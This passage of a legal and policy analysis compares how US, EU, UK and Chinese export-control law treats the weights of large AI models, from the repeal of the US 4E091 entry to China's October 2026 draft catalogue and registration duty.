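The entry remained in the published regulations during that time. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the legal position. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) records that one version of the Commerce Department's announcement said the department had "announced" a rescission and another said it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process. GAO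 concluded in May 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule was still in effect, and that the policy of not enforcing it was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. On that view, a company that exported controlled weights without a licence after 15 May 2025 broke a regulation that the government had promised not to enforce.

The promise did not cover requirements older than the AI Diffusion Rule. In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS (2026) explained that it therefore still required licences for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. There was no older list requirement for weights, so by the same reasoning the policy suspended 4E091 completely. When Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, it used an is-informed letter rather than reviving the entry.

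An interim final rule formally removed weights from the list with effect from 19 November 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 74970). In the summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS writes that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that the changes formalise the rescission announced in 2025. The summary gives no separate reason for removing weights. The accompanying BIS press release (2026) mentions neither weights nor the repeal.

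The stated reasons for the repeal date from May 2025, when, according to GAO, Commerce called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI. These reasons don't address BIS's earlier argument that a single leak of a dangerous model would be hard to reverse. The repeal is better evidence that the administration disliked the whole framework than that it had decided weights should never be on a control list.

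BIS kept some of the framework's provisions on chips. According to Morrison Foerster, these include a licence exception for companies that manufacture advanced computing equipment and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. The new rule also added a control on chips for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied only to items described in 4E091, so without that entry it covers nothing.

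### How a closed weight file is classified now

With 4E091 gone, the nearest entry is 4E001, which covers technology for the development, production or use of listed computers and software. The version of 4E001 that BIS published in January 2025 excludes technology for the use of computers listed in 4A090, which are those with advanced AI chips. That exclusion would apply even if weights counted as technology for the use of an AI server because the server needs them to run the model. Weights would also fail the "required" test, because the server has the same controlled performance whichever model it runs.

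The list does mention weights in 4A004, which covers "neural computers", devices whose hardware can change the weights of the connections between their components. This entry is for machines, so it does not apply to a file of chatbot weights.

A specialised model could still fall under another entry. Suppose a company trains a model to design the computers listed in 4A090. If the model's weights counted as software, they might be "specially designed" for developing listed equipment and fall under 4D090. If they counted as technology, 4E001 would control them only if they met the "required" test.

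The weights of a general-purpose closed model do not fit any of these entries, so they would be classified as EAR99. This is an inference from how the list works, and a developer that wants certainty can ask BIS for a classification. The inference also assumes that weights are technology or software, which again depends on the general definitions now that 4E091 is gone.

| Transfer of closed weights trained with more than 10^26 operations | Under 4E091 as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
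|---|---|---|
| American developer copies them to its own data centre in India | Licence exception, if storage was secure enough | No licence |
| American developer sends them to an Indian company | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence, unless the end use or recipient is prohibited |
| American developer sends them to a company in China | Licence, with a presumption of denial | No licence, unless the end use or recipient is prohibited |
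| American developer gives a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff in California access to them | No licence | No licence, unless the end use or recipient is prohibited |
| Polish company trains them in Warsaw on American-controlled chips and gives them to another Polish company | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Generally outside the American regulations |

The table applies where the weights are unpublished, no other entry covers them and BIS has not sent the developer an is-informed letter. The November rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

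## EU and UK law: no entry for weights, control by end use

Neither the EU nor the UK lists weights, so the need for a licence depends mostly on who will receive the file and why, as it has in the United States since November 2026. The two systems share much of their wording because Britain kept the EU's older dual-use regulation when it left, but they differ in some details that matter a good deal for a general-purpose model. British ministers can also block a sale of weights under an investment law, without classifying the weights.

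### What the lists cover

The EU's common control list is Annex I to *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), usually called the Dual-Use Regulation. The European Commission normally updates it once a year. The current version took effect on 20 November 2026, a day after the United States removed its entry for weights. *Check your material master*, an exporters' guide from the customs-software company AEB, summarises the additions, which include equipment for making advanced chips, more types of integrated circuit, a ceramic powder, technology for gas-turbine compressors and certain libraries in the information-security category. None of these additions covers AI models. The libraries are the closest in form to a weight file, but their category deals with encryption and similar protections.

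The lists control AI mainly through hardware. Entry 3A501a16 covers advanced integrated circuits, and 4A507 covers computers that contain them. In Britain these began as national entries. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2024/04* (2024), a notice to exporters, introduced three entries for emerging technologies such as quantum computing and semiconductors, which the UK had agreed with like-minded countries. A later notice, reproduced in Chamber International's *TE 2025/06* (2025), describes the chip entry as aimed at circuits "most suitable for AI training".

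The EU brought items of this kind into Annex I in November 2025, and Britain moved its national entries to the matching "500 series" codes a month later. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/30* (2025) lists 23 additions to the British list, 17 of them former national entries. Twenty are goods, two are technology and one is software that extracts chip designs from microscope images. According to the notice, Britain uses the same codes because the EU list applies directly in Northern Ireland, so a difference between the lists would mean different rules for exporters in Belfast and London.

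Training a model on listed chips does not make the model a listed item. Technology for making such chips can need a licence, but a chatbot's weights are not information for making chips. Neither the EU nor the UK has a counterpart to the American foreign direct product rule, which for a time brought foreign-trained weights under US law because of the hardware used to train them.

### National entries in the EU

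Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation lets a member state ban the export of an unlisted item, or require a licence for it, on grounds of public security or human rights. A member state could therefore list weights without agreement at EU level or in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The Commission publishes these national lists together. The July 2026 edition covers Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). The Dutch list concentrates on chip-making equipment, and Finland's covers high-performance processors and related computers and technology. A longer notice from May, *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), sets out measures in other countries. Germany's entries include quantum computers and heavy trucks for North Korea, and the French orders cover helicopters, tear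 gas, quantum computing and advanced electronics.

Latvia's and Lithuania's national lists would affect some models indirectly. Latvia controls software for intelligence services that is specially designed to covertly extract, destroy or change information on computers. This might cover a package that included a model built for hacking. Lithuania bans the export of many goods, including computers, through its road crossings with non-EU countries. On its face, this ban would stop a server storing a model from crossing into Belarus by road, but would not stop the model from being sent online.

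Spain came closest to naming AI. The preamble to the Ministerio de Economía, Comercio y Empresa's *Orden ECM/551/2025* (2025) includes artificial intelligence among the fields that Spain was bringing under control. According to the preamble, Wassenaar members had identified and debated these technologies as especially relevant to non-proliferation. The order has an entry for computers that contain certain advanced chips. Its notes mention "modifiable weights" only to explain how to count a chip's operations.

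A year later, the ministry's *Orden ECM/536/2026* cut the national list back to fields that EU rules did not yet cover. *Spain's export controls regime*, a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, reports that AI was among the technologies that had moved into the EU framework. Since the EU entries concern chips and computers, Spain's "artificial intelligence" controls also seem to have been about hardware.

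Under Article 10, officials in one member state can also require a licence for an item on another member state's published list. This does not happen automatically. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs explains in *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists* that the authority informs the exporter that it has to apply. If Finland listed weights, French officials could use the Finnish entry to require a licence for an export that worried them, but other French exporters could carry on as before.

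Some governments have broader powers that do not depend on a list. Under a Finnish act of 2024 (Finlex), the foreign ministry requires a licence for unlisted items if their use could significantly endanger public security or Finland's national security. The act does not limit this power to weapons or embargoed countries. Germany can restrict an individual transaction to protect its essential security interests, and a French decree allows the government to ban unlisted exports or require a licence for them on public-security grounds. All these powers could apply to model weights if officials learn of the transfer in time.

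### The EU's catch-all controls

Sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU's customs territory is an export, and so is making it available electronically to someone there. *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's summary of the Regulation on EUR-Lex, includes individual researchers among possible exporters. A doctoral student who emails a specialised model to a colleague in Brazil is therefore in the same legal position as a company that does the same, and SIPRI warns that some researchers may not realise this.

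Sending weights from Paris to Berlin is not an export and seldom needs a licence, unless the weights count as one of the EU's most sensitive listed items, such as stealth technology. The Regulation also has no general deemed-export rule, so a French laboratory that gives an engineer from India access to a weight file in Paris does not export the file to India. Separate rules on technical assistance can apply in dangerous cases.

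Article 4 is the EU's main catch-all control. It covers weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military end use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for military items already exported from the EU without authorisation.

Whether the exporter needs a licence also depends on what it knows. If the national authority has told the exporter that the item is or may be intended for one of these uses, it needs a licence. If the exporter is aware of such a use, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. A member state can also require one when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

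According to the Official Journal, 16 of the 27 member states have adopted the suspicion rule, including Italy, Sweden, Austria and Finland (Belgium has it only in Flanders and Wallonia). France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland are among the 11 that have not. The difference matters more for weights than for most goods, because an exporter can usually infer something about a buyer's plans from the model of specialised pump it orders, but almost nothing from an order for a chatbot's weights. The exporter may notice odd payment details or an evasive customer without knowing of any weapons project. A company in Stockholm would have to apply for a licence on such evidence, but one in Paris would not.

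"Military end use" is also narrower than it sounds. It covers three activities:

- building the item into equipment on the EU states' military lists;
- using production, test or analytical equipment to develop, make or maintain such equipment;
- using unfinished products in a factory that makes it.

Suppose an army research institute wants the weights of a general chatbot. If it builds the model into a drone's targeting system, the model is incorporated into a military item. If its engineers use the model to check missile calculations, the question is whether a weight file counts as "analytical equipment", which is doubtful because export law treats weights as technology or software. (The rule on missiles for weapons of mass destruction might apply instead.) If the staff only use the model to translate documents and write reports, the military end-use rule does not seem to apply, even though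 the customer is an army.

The meaning of "embargo" creates another gap. The Regulation counts only embargoes based on a decision or common position of the Council of the EU, a decision of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding resolution of the UN Security Council. The EU's embargo on China is based on a political declaration that European leaders made in 1989. On a plain reading, the military control therefore does not apply to China, though member states have differed on this. The gap matters because China received 25% of the EU's dual-use exports by value in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

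### Surveillance tools

Article 5 adds a catch-all control on cyber-surveillance items. *The new EU dual-use regulation enters into force*, an advisory from the law firm Hughes Hubbard, describes the control's purpose as keeping such items from people complicit in serious human rights violations. The authority can require a licence by informing the exporter that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. This control does not depend on an embargo, so it can apply to China. Ten member states, again counting Belgium in part, also require exporters to act if they suspect such a use, and France is not among them.

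The control covers only cyber-surveillance items, which must be specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. A general chatbot does not meet that test, although a police force could use one to sort through millions of intercepted messages. A version that a developer fine-tuned to search intercepted messages for dissidents probably would meet it, if weights count as software or technology.

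In its 2024 guidelines for exporters of surveillance tools, the Commission notes that facial recognition has many uses and does not automatically fall under Article 5, though systems that can monitor or analyse stored video may. The same reasoning suggests that a language model's purpose and adaptation will matter more than its ability to analyse text.

### The UK's end-use controls

British export controls rest on the Export Control Order 2008, which contains the military list and national entries, and on the retained version of *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), which contains the dual-use list. Article 4 of the retained regulation closely resembles its EU successor, except that the Secretary of State replaces the national authority. In Northern Ireland the EU's Dual-Use Regulation applies instead, as the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2021/12* (2021) explains, so exporters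 there must comply with its Article 5, which has no direct equivalent in Great Britain.

British law is stricter in other ways. An exporter that suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction needs a licence unless it has made reasonable enquiries and is satisfied that there is none. The Order also restricts transferring software or technology within the UK when the person transferring it knows that it is for such weapons abroad. This is the closest British equivalent to a deemed export, but it depends on the intended use rather than the recipient's nationality.

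Britain also widened its military control in May 2022. The government can now require a licence for unlisted items intended for the armed forces, police or security services of an embargoed destination, which for this purpose includes China, whatever those bodies plan to do with the items. The wider control applies only once the government has informed the exporter, so companies do not have to decide for themselves whether a police customer triggers it. Osborne Clarke's *Sanctions and export control* (2026) records further end-use controls, tied to sanctions, in force since 13 May 2026.

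### Blocking the purchase: the National Security and Investment Act

The UK can also use the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers examine deals that give someone control of a company or an asset, and block them if they pose a risk to national security. Assets include land, physical objects, and ideas, information or techniques with industrial, commercial or other economic value. The Act's examples include databases, source code, algorithms and software.

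A closed model's weights plainly have economic value, and a licence to run a copy would normally give the buyer a right to use the information, or to use it more than before. That is enough, so ministers would not have to decide whether the file is software, whether it is "necessary" for some product or which list entry describes it.

The first transaction the government blocked under the Act was a technology licence. The University of Manchester had agreed to license its SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 vision sensors, which process images on the sensor chip itself, to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The licence would have let the company use the university's intellectual property to develop, test, manufacture, use and sell products. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) prevented the acquisition.

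In three sentences, the notice states that the technology had dual-use applications, that it could help build defence or technological capabilities that might present a national security risk, and that this risk would arise when the intellectual property passed to the buyer. The notice doesn't cite a control list entry, name a weapon or allege that the company had a military customer. A minister could write almost the same reasoning about the weights of a powerful model.

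An exporter must get a licence before a controlled export, but the Act does not require anyone to notify the government of an asset deal. Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) notes that the Manchester deal fell outside the mandatory notification rules for this reason, and that the government had received a voluntary notification. AI is one of the 17 sensitive sectors in which buyers must notify the government, but only when they acquire a large enough stake in a company. The original 2021 definition of the AI sector was also fairly narrow. It covered AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics and for cyber security, so the developer of a general chatbot might not have fallen within it.

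A sale of weights could therefore go through without the government knowing. Ministers can call in a deal for up to five years afterwards, as long as they act within six months of learning about it, but a buyer that has had the file for a year may have copied it many times. The Act also doesn't cover a developer copying weights to its own server abroad, because nobody new gains a right to use them. Theft isn't covered because a thief acquires no legal right.

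### One weight file, sent from Paris and from London

Suppose a French company and a British company each sell a copy of the unpublished weights of a general-purpose chatbot to a commercial laboratory in Singapore that wants to build a customer-service product. Neither company needs an export licence, because no control list covers the weights, Singapore is not under an embargo and nothing suggests a weapons project. UK ministers could still call in the British company's sale, but they would have little reason to for such an ordinary product.

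The legal position changes if the buyer is a military research institute in Myanmar, which is under both EU and UK arms embargoes. The table also includes a similar institute in China, the case where EU and UK law differ most.

| Buyer and use | From Paris | From London |
|---|---|---|
| Institute in Myanmar, to build the model into a targeting system | The company has to report what it knows, and French officials can require a licence | Much the same, and ministers can also block the sale under the investment law |
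| Institute in Myanmar, for translation and office work | Military catch-all probably does not apply; France could use its public-security power | Licence needed if the government informs the company |
| Institute in China, for translation and office work | Military catch-all does not apply; France could use its public-security power | Licence needed if the government informs the company |
| Institute in either country, for work on a nuclear weapon | Licence needed once officials inform the company, which has to report what it knows | Licence needed on knowledge or unresolved suspicion, or once informed |

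Sanctions law applies on top of this. If the institute is subject to an asset freeze, it may forbid the sale whatever the use.

If the laboratory in Singapore later passes its copy to the institute in Myanmar, the original exporter has not made a second export. French and British law do not control later transfers of an unlisted item abroad, as American re-export rules can, so the transfer has to be stopped before the first sale. If the French company already knew that the laboratory was buying on the institute's behalf, it would have to treat Myanmar as the destination. But a company that sells to an honest laboratory with careless security breaks no French or British export rule.

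### Whether to add an entry

Neither the EU nor the UK seems close to listing weights. In June 2026, the Commission announced a full review of the Dual-Use Regulation to find shortcomings and respond to new challenges, but it did not mention AI models. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission thinks changes may be needed to address emerging security threats while reducing the burden on business. The consultation closed on 15 October 2026. The UK government's notices on emerging technology have addressed AI through the chips used to train it.

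If the Commission wanted an entry for weights, it would not have to wait for Wassenaar. A January 2024 white paper proposed a way to list items that most members of an export control group support but some block. The Commission would amend Annex I under Article 17(1), according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. The British and EU entries for advanced chips show that like-minded governments can coordinate new controls without unanimous agreement in Wassenaar. The obstacle for weights is that these governments have not agreed on what to control, and the United States has just abandoned the only entry that could have served as a model.

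The best argument for an entry is that end-use controls depend on information that sellers of a general-purpose model rarely have. A listed item needs a licence before it leaves, so officials see the transaction while they can still stop it. An entry would also remove the difference between Stockholm and Paris. It need not burden most trade with close partners, because EU general authorisations already cover many listed items going to ten countries, including the United States, Japan and the UK. A licence requirement is also not a ban. In 2024, member states refused 487 dual-use transactions and authorised exports worth €77.6 billion.

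The first argument against a control-list entry for weights is that the file is hard to describe. A threshold based on computing power would cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and would need counting rules like the American ones. SIPRI argues that controlling every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and commercial trade. An entry would also miss weights that a developer has published, since these are generally exempt, and it would not stop a company from keeping its model in Europe and selling access to it.

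These objections are strongest against a broad entry for large models. They apply less to SIPRI's own proposal to list specific sensitive systems, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that would make the data and models behind them easier to classify. Such systems have a recognisable purpose, so an exporter could tell whether it was selling one. The entry would still not cover a general chatbot sold to a military institute. For that case, SIPRI suggests extending military end-use controls to certain high-risk destinations and users, which would go further than the UK's 2022 change. The extended controls would cover an institute that wants a model for office work, but officials would still have to find out about the sale.

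## Weights as technology in China's export catalogue

Of the four jurisdictions, only China currently proposes to list weights. Under its draft of October 2026, a company would need a licence to send a large closed model abroad, regardless of the buyer or intended use.

### Two tracks

China controls technology exports under two sets of rules, both administered by the commerce ministry (MOFCOM). One is the Export Control Law, which, with its dual-use list, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. Under this law, a controlled item includes the technical data related to it. MOFCOM interpreted this broadly in Announcement No. 62 of 2025, on rare-earth technology, which gives design drawings, process parameters, machining programs and simulation data as examples of technology. The code for the technology, 1E902, follows the same numbering as the Western lists. The announcement also used the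 law's catch-all control, which required a licence even for uncontrolled goods, technology or services if the exporter knew that they would materially help rare-earth work abroad.

The other track rests on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports. It includes the catalogue that MOFCOM keeps with the science ministry (MOST), and companies may freely export technologies that are not in the catalogue. The grounds for listing a technology are broad and, in CSET's translation, include national security, the public interest, public morality, health and the environment. The catalogue bans the export of formulas for calligraphy ink, for example.

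The ministries have put AI models on this second track. Their October notice cites the Foreign Trade Law and the technology regulations, and does not mention the Export Control Law. They have not explained the choice, but they probably made it because the catalogue already had AI entries and because most large models are commercial products, which they can list there without describing them as military. A newsletter from the consultancy Trivium, reposted on Personal Learnings, describes the catalogue as routine industrial policy and the use of the dual-use list as more confrontational.

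Any dual-use technology in the catalogue falls under the first track, export control management. The ministries said so when they published the current catalogue in December 2023 and again when they revised it in July 2025. Some of the AI technologies in the new draft, such as AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, have obvious military uses, so MOFCOM could later move them, or the weights of some models, to the dual-use list.

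The choice of track also matters for foreign staff. The Export Control Law covers giving a controlled item to a foreign person or organisation, much like the American deemed-export rule, whereas the catalogue controls transfers out of China. On a plain reading, a Beijing laboratory that lets an engineer from India work with restricted weights does not export them under the catalogue unless a copy leaves China.

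### What counts as technology

Each code in the Chinese catalogue gives the year of listing, the industry, a sequence number, and J for prohibited or X for restricted. For example, 252604X is a restricted battery-materials entry that the ministries added in 2025 under the chemical industry. Unlike the codes in the Western lists, the Chinese codes do not separate software from technology. Each entry then gives the technology's name and its "control points", which describe what exporters may not freely send abroad.

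The control points cover know-how, code and files. In CSET's translation, they include algorithms and code tables for encrypting satellite commands, encryption software and hardware, databases of geographical measurements, and the genetic resources of silkworms. An exporter does not have to determine whether these things are programs or whether they are "necessary" for a product.

The existing entry closest to a weight file is probably the ban on exporting "China's models of earth's gravity field", which the catalogue lists as geodetic measurement technology. Such a model resembles a weight file because it is usually a table of coefficients that scientists have fitted to a very large number of measurements, and a program needs the table to calculate the strength of gravity at a given place.

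The catalogue distinguishes technology from products. MOFCOM's spokesperson stated, in answers published with the October notice, that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls. A company could argue that a trained model is a product, since training is the technology that makes it. The draft rules out this argument by listing the model's weights. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, instead treats the product as the service that customers use, such as an app, and says that selling access to it is not a technology export.

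### From TikTok to large models

AI first appeared in the catalogue on 28 August 2020. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an order banning transactions with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* records that the additions included AI interactive interface technology and technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis. Exports of both were restricted, so ByteDance would have needed a Chinese licence to sell TikTok together with its recommendation system.

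These entries describe what a system does and set no threshold for its size or performance. They were in the catalogue well before most people had heard of large language models, and a chatbot company could reasonably have been unsure whether its product was an "interactive interface". The ministries published a new draft in December 2022 and a full replacement catalogue a year later. The July 2025 revision changed entries on building, batteries and metals but did not change those on AI.

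Work on the current draft began in the first half of 2026, according to Yuyuan Tantian. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks from June between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. In July, RANE's *china beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced ai models* (2026) summarised a Reuters report that the restrictions might cover both open-weight and closed models. Officials were also considering whether to treat the theft or leaking of model technology as a national security offence. Later that month, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the proposals extended to training data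 and chip designs.

The draft that followed was milder than the strictest of these options, because the ministries chose to make open releases easy.

### What the draft would restrict

MOFCOM and MOST published the draft on 16 October 2026 with Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Fourteen would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The four groups of AI technologies are large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), computing clusters and information processing.

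The table lists the main AI proposals as described by Yuyuan Tantian, Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and the ministry's spokesperson.

| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Large models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited |
| Large models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Restricted |
| Large models that meet any one of three thresholds | Restricted |
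| Agents above a set level of performance | Restricted |
| Agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Design of AI chips with stacked (2.5D or 3D) structures | Restricted |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories in Chinese data law. Core data is the more sensitive of the two and includes data on national security and vital parts of the economy.

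For a large model that meets a threshold, the restriction covers the weights, key checkpoints, source code and architecture, whereas the American entry 4E091 covered only the weights. Including checkpoints makes sense, because otherwise a developer could send a partner a copy saved a week before training ended. Restricting the architecture is harder to justify, because a description of it gives the recipient much less than the trained weights do.

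The thresholds for large models are:

- more than 10^26 operations of training compute
- more than 2 trillion parameters
- capability that ranks in the global top ten

The compute figure is the same as in 4E091, so Chinese developers will have the same questions about which operations count toward it.

The parameter threshold is much easier to apply, since anyone with the file can count the numbers in it. It also catches some models that the compute test would miss. Suppose that a model has 2.5 trillion weights but uses only 100 billion of them for each token. Using BIS's rough formula, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes:

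- 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations

That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold, yet the model is restricted because of its size. Parameter count is a poor measure of capability. A developer could keep its next model at 1.9 trillion parameters and train it for longer, and only the other two tests could then restrict it.

The top-ten test is the least predictable. A model's rank depends on which benchmarks someone uses and on what competitors have released. A company might sign a contract when its model ranks twelfth and find it ranked ninth on the day of delivery, perhaps because an evaluator has changed its tests. A model can also drop out of the top ten, and it can then be exported freely if it is under the other two thresholds, even though the file has not changed. This makes some sense because the ministries have promised to remove technologies from the catalogue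 once they are no longer advanced, and a moving threshold partly does this automatically. The threshold in 4E091 could also move, but BIS planned to publish guidance on it, and Chinese developers would need similar guidance.

Under the test based on training data, the ministries will have to rely on the developer's records, because an official can't tell from a weight file whether core data went into it.

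### Registration before export

The thresholds already have some legal effect. Since 16 October 2026, a company has had to register on MOFCOM's online system before it exports any technology in the draft. Announcement No. 48 gives four triggers:

1. transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property
2. licensing technology in China for use abroad
3. a change of the technology's owner or actual controller to a foreign entity
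4. any other case in which MOFCOM tells the company to register

The third covers a foreign takeover of a Chinese laboratory, even if no copy of the weights leaves China. Foreign purchases of AI companies were already sensitive. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, includes Meta's blocked acquisition of Manus, a developer of AI agents.

The company reports who it is, who will receive the technology, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. It may put several technologies on one form if it sends them to one recipient at the same time, but otherwise it generally has to fill in a separate form for each. It must also report exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology falls within the draft.

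Registration is a duty to report, and Announcement No. 48 sets no test that a transfer must pass. In principle, a company could register the export of a technology the ministries intend to ban, although it would be unwise to go ahead. The first results came out on 22 October, when Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two of the best-known Chinese model developers, had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. The headline of AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) blurred the distinction by describing registration as approval.

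Both companies had finished within six days of the announcement, so the procedure can be fast. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes mainly from an account close to the government whose aim was to reassure the market. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) notes that neither company had immediately replied to Reuters. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (Cailian Press, 2026) adds that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones. A company can therefore apparently register a model before releasing it, which would make the duty less of an obstacle to a launch.

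The penalties for breaking technology-export rules have also grown. A State Council order in force since 15 September 2026 lets the authorities bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on export control or technology exports and may have endangered industrial or technological security. According to the Shenzhen trade bulletin, the order sets no maximum length for these bans, whereas its bans for other offences last from six months to three years. A Chinese engineer who sends a restricted checkpoint to a colleague abroad could therefore be barred from leaving the country, and the authorities would not have to prove that the transfer did any damage.

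### The government's reasons and the industry's worries

MOFCOM's spokesperson called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. For AI, the spokesperson gave safety as the main reason. The worry was that non-state groups could obtain AI that writes malicious code, which could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. The spokesperson also argued that other major economies controlled the same technologies, though the United States was about to remove its entry for weights.

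The safety argument supports the ban on malicious-code technology well, but it supports the thresholds for large models less well. A model with far fewer than 2 trillion parameters can write malicious code, and many larger ones will be used for routine work such as answering customer emails. The argument is also hard to reconcile with automatic licences for open releases, because a criminal group can download an open model as easily as anyone else. Yuyuan Tantian answers that testing a model for dangers costs far less than training one, so open weights allow many more institutions to test it. That is a reasonable argument for open release, but it doesn't explain why sending the same file to a single foreign company needs closer review.

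The thresholds make more sense as a way to protect China's technological position. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that updating the catalogue helps prevent certain cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". A private licence for a top-ten model could give one foreign competitor an advantage, and a takeover could give it the whole laboratory. An open release at least gives Chinese companies the same access as foreign ones.

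Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the draft, whose thresholds apply to every destination, with the American approach of dividing countries into tiers. Countries will probably still be treated somewhat differently in practice, because the ministry has promised easier treatment for exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint work, and officials reviewing licence applications will know the destination.

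Companies seem to be most worried about uncertainty. Two lawyers from the Dacheng firm, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, took part in the consultations before the draft. They told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed some control points in response to companies' comments, and that companies now mostly wanted clearer operating guidance. The founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told Cailian Press that smaller companies had previously held back abroad because they had to guess where the limits were. The founder regarded the two registrations as a useful model.

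These people were speaking to Chinese media, which are unlikely to print harsh criticism of a ministry's new policy. Chinese researchers were more critical in an earlier study, summarised in the Trivium newsletter, and called the management of the catalogue "weak". The newsletter describes the system as opaque, slow and more reactive than strategic. The researchers wanted a structured test, based on American practice, for deciding which technologies to restrict. Numerical thresholds partly address that complaint, but companies still don't know how long a licence for a large model will take or on what grounds the ministries would refuse one.

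Foreign users also worry about whether Chinese developers will keep releasing open models. Before the draft appeared, Gradient Flow wrote that it did not expect these models to disappear but advised against taking future releases for granted.

### After the consultation

Comments closed on 15 November 2026. By early December the ministries had not published a final catalogue, which is unsurprising given how long earlier ones took. The draft of 30 December 2022, which CSET (2023) translated, became final on 21 December 2023, almost a year later. The next draft took about six and a half months, from 2 January 2025 to its adoption that July (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*). At the same pace, the AI entries would become final between late April and early October 2027.

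The ministries may move faster this time because they consulted companies before publishing the draft. They could also change the thresholds. The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect, so it may be the only Chinese control on most weights for many months.

### A closed model on servers in Singapore

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai has a closed model with 2.5 trillion parameters. A company in Singapore wants to run it on its own servers for banks that don't want their data to leave the country. The laboratory agrees to license the model and send the weights. It trained the model without core or important data, and the Singapore company has no military customers.

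The model falls under the draft because it has more than 2 trillion parameters. Meeting one threshold is enough, so its compute and rank do not matter. Rounding the weights to fewer bits would shrink the file but leave the number of parameters the same. The exclusion for technology already in the public domain does not apply, because the laboratory has never released the model.

The deal is an export because the laboratory is licensing technology in China for use abroad, which is the second trigger for registration. The ministry's spokesperson also confirmed that deploying a restricted model locally overseas is a technology export. There is an exclusion for lightweight deployment on users' own devices, but it would not plausibly cover a model that takes up several terabytes on a partner's servers.

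In December 2026 the laboratory therefore has to register before it sends the file. It names the partner, gives Singapore as the destination, and describes the model, its use and the expected licence fee. If it had signed the contract in September and sent only part of the file by 16 October, it would have to register that transfer too. An improved version of the model six months later would probably need a new registration.

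If the draft becomes final without changes, the laboratory will need a licence. The technology regulations, which date from 2001, provide for two stages:

1. The company applies to MOFCOM, which reviews the technology together with MOST within 30 working days. If they approve, MOFCOM issues a letter of intent. Only then may the company hold substantive negotiations with the foreign partner and sign a contract.
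2. The company submits the signed contract, and MOFCOM has 15 working days to decide on the licence itself.

If the ministries used all the time allowed, the two stages would take nine weeks, excluding negotiations. Software companies are used to talking to customers before doing the paperwork, so the order of the steps may bother them more than the delay.

Automatic licensing would remove most of this wait, but the laboratory does not qualify if it licenses the model to someone else. The spokesperson's example of a lower-risk case was deployment on the company's own cloud abroad, so the laboratory could expect almost immediate approval if it ran the same file in its own data centre in Singapore and served the banks from there. The risk is higher when a partner has a copy on its own servers, because the partner could pass it on or study it and the laboratory would find it hard to stop that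 from Shanghai.

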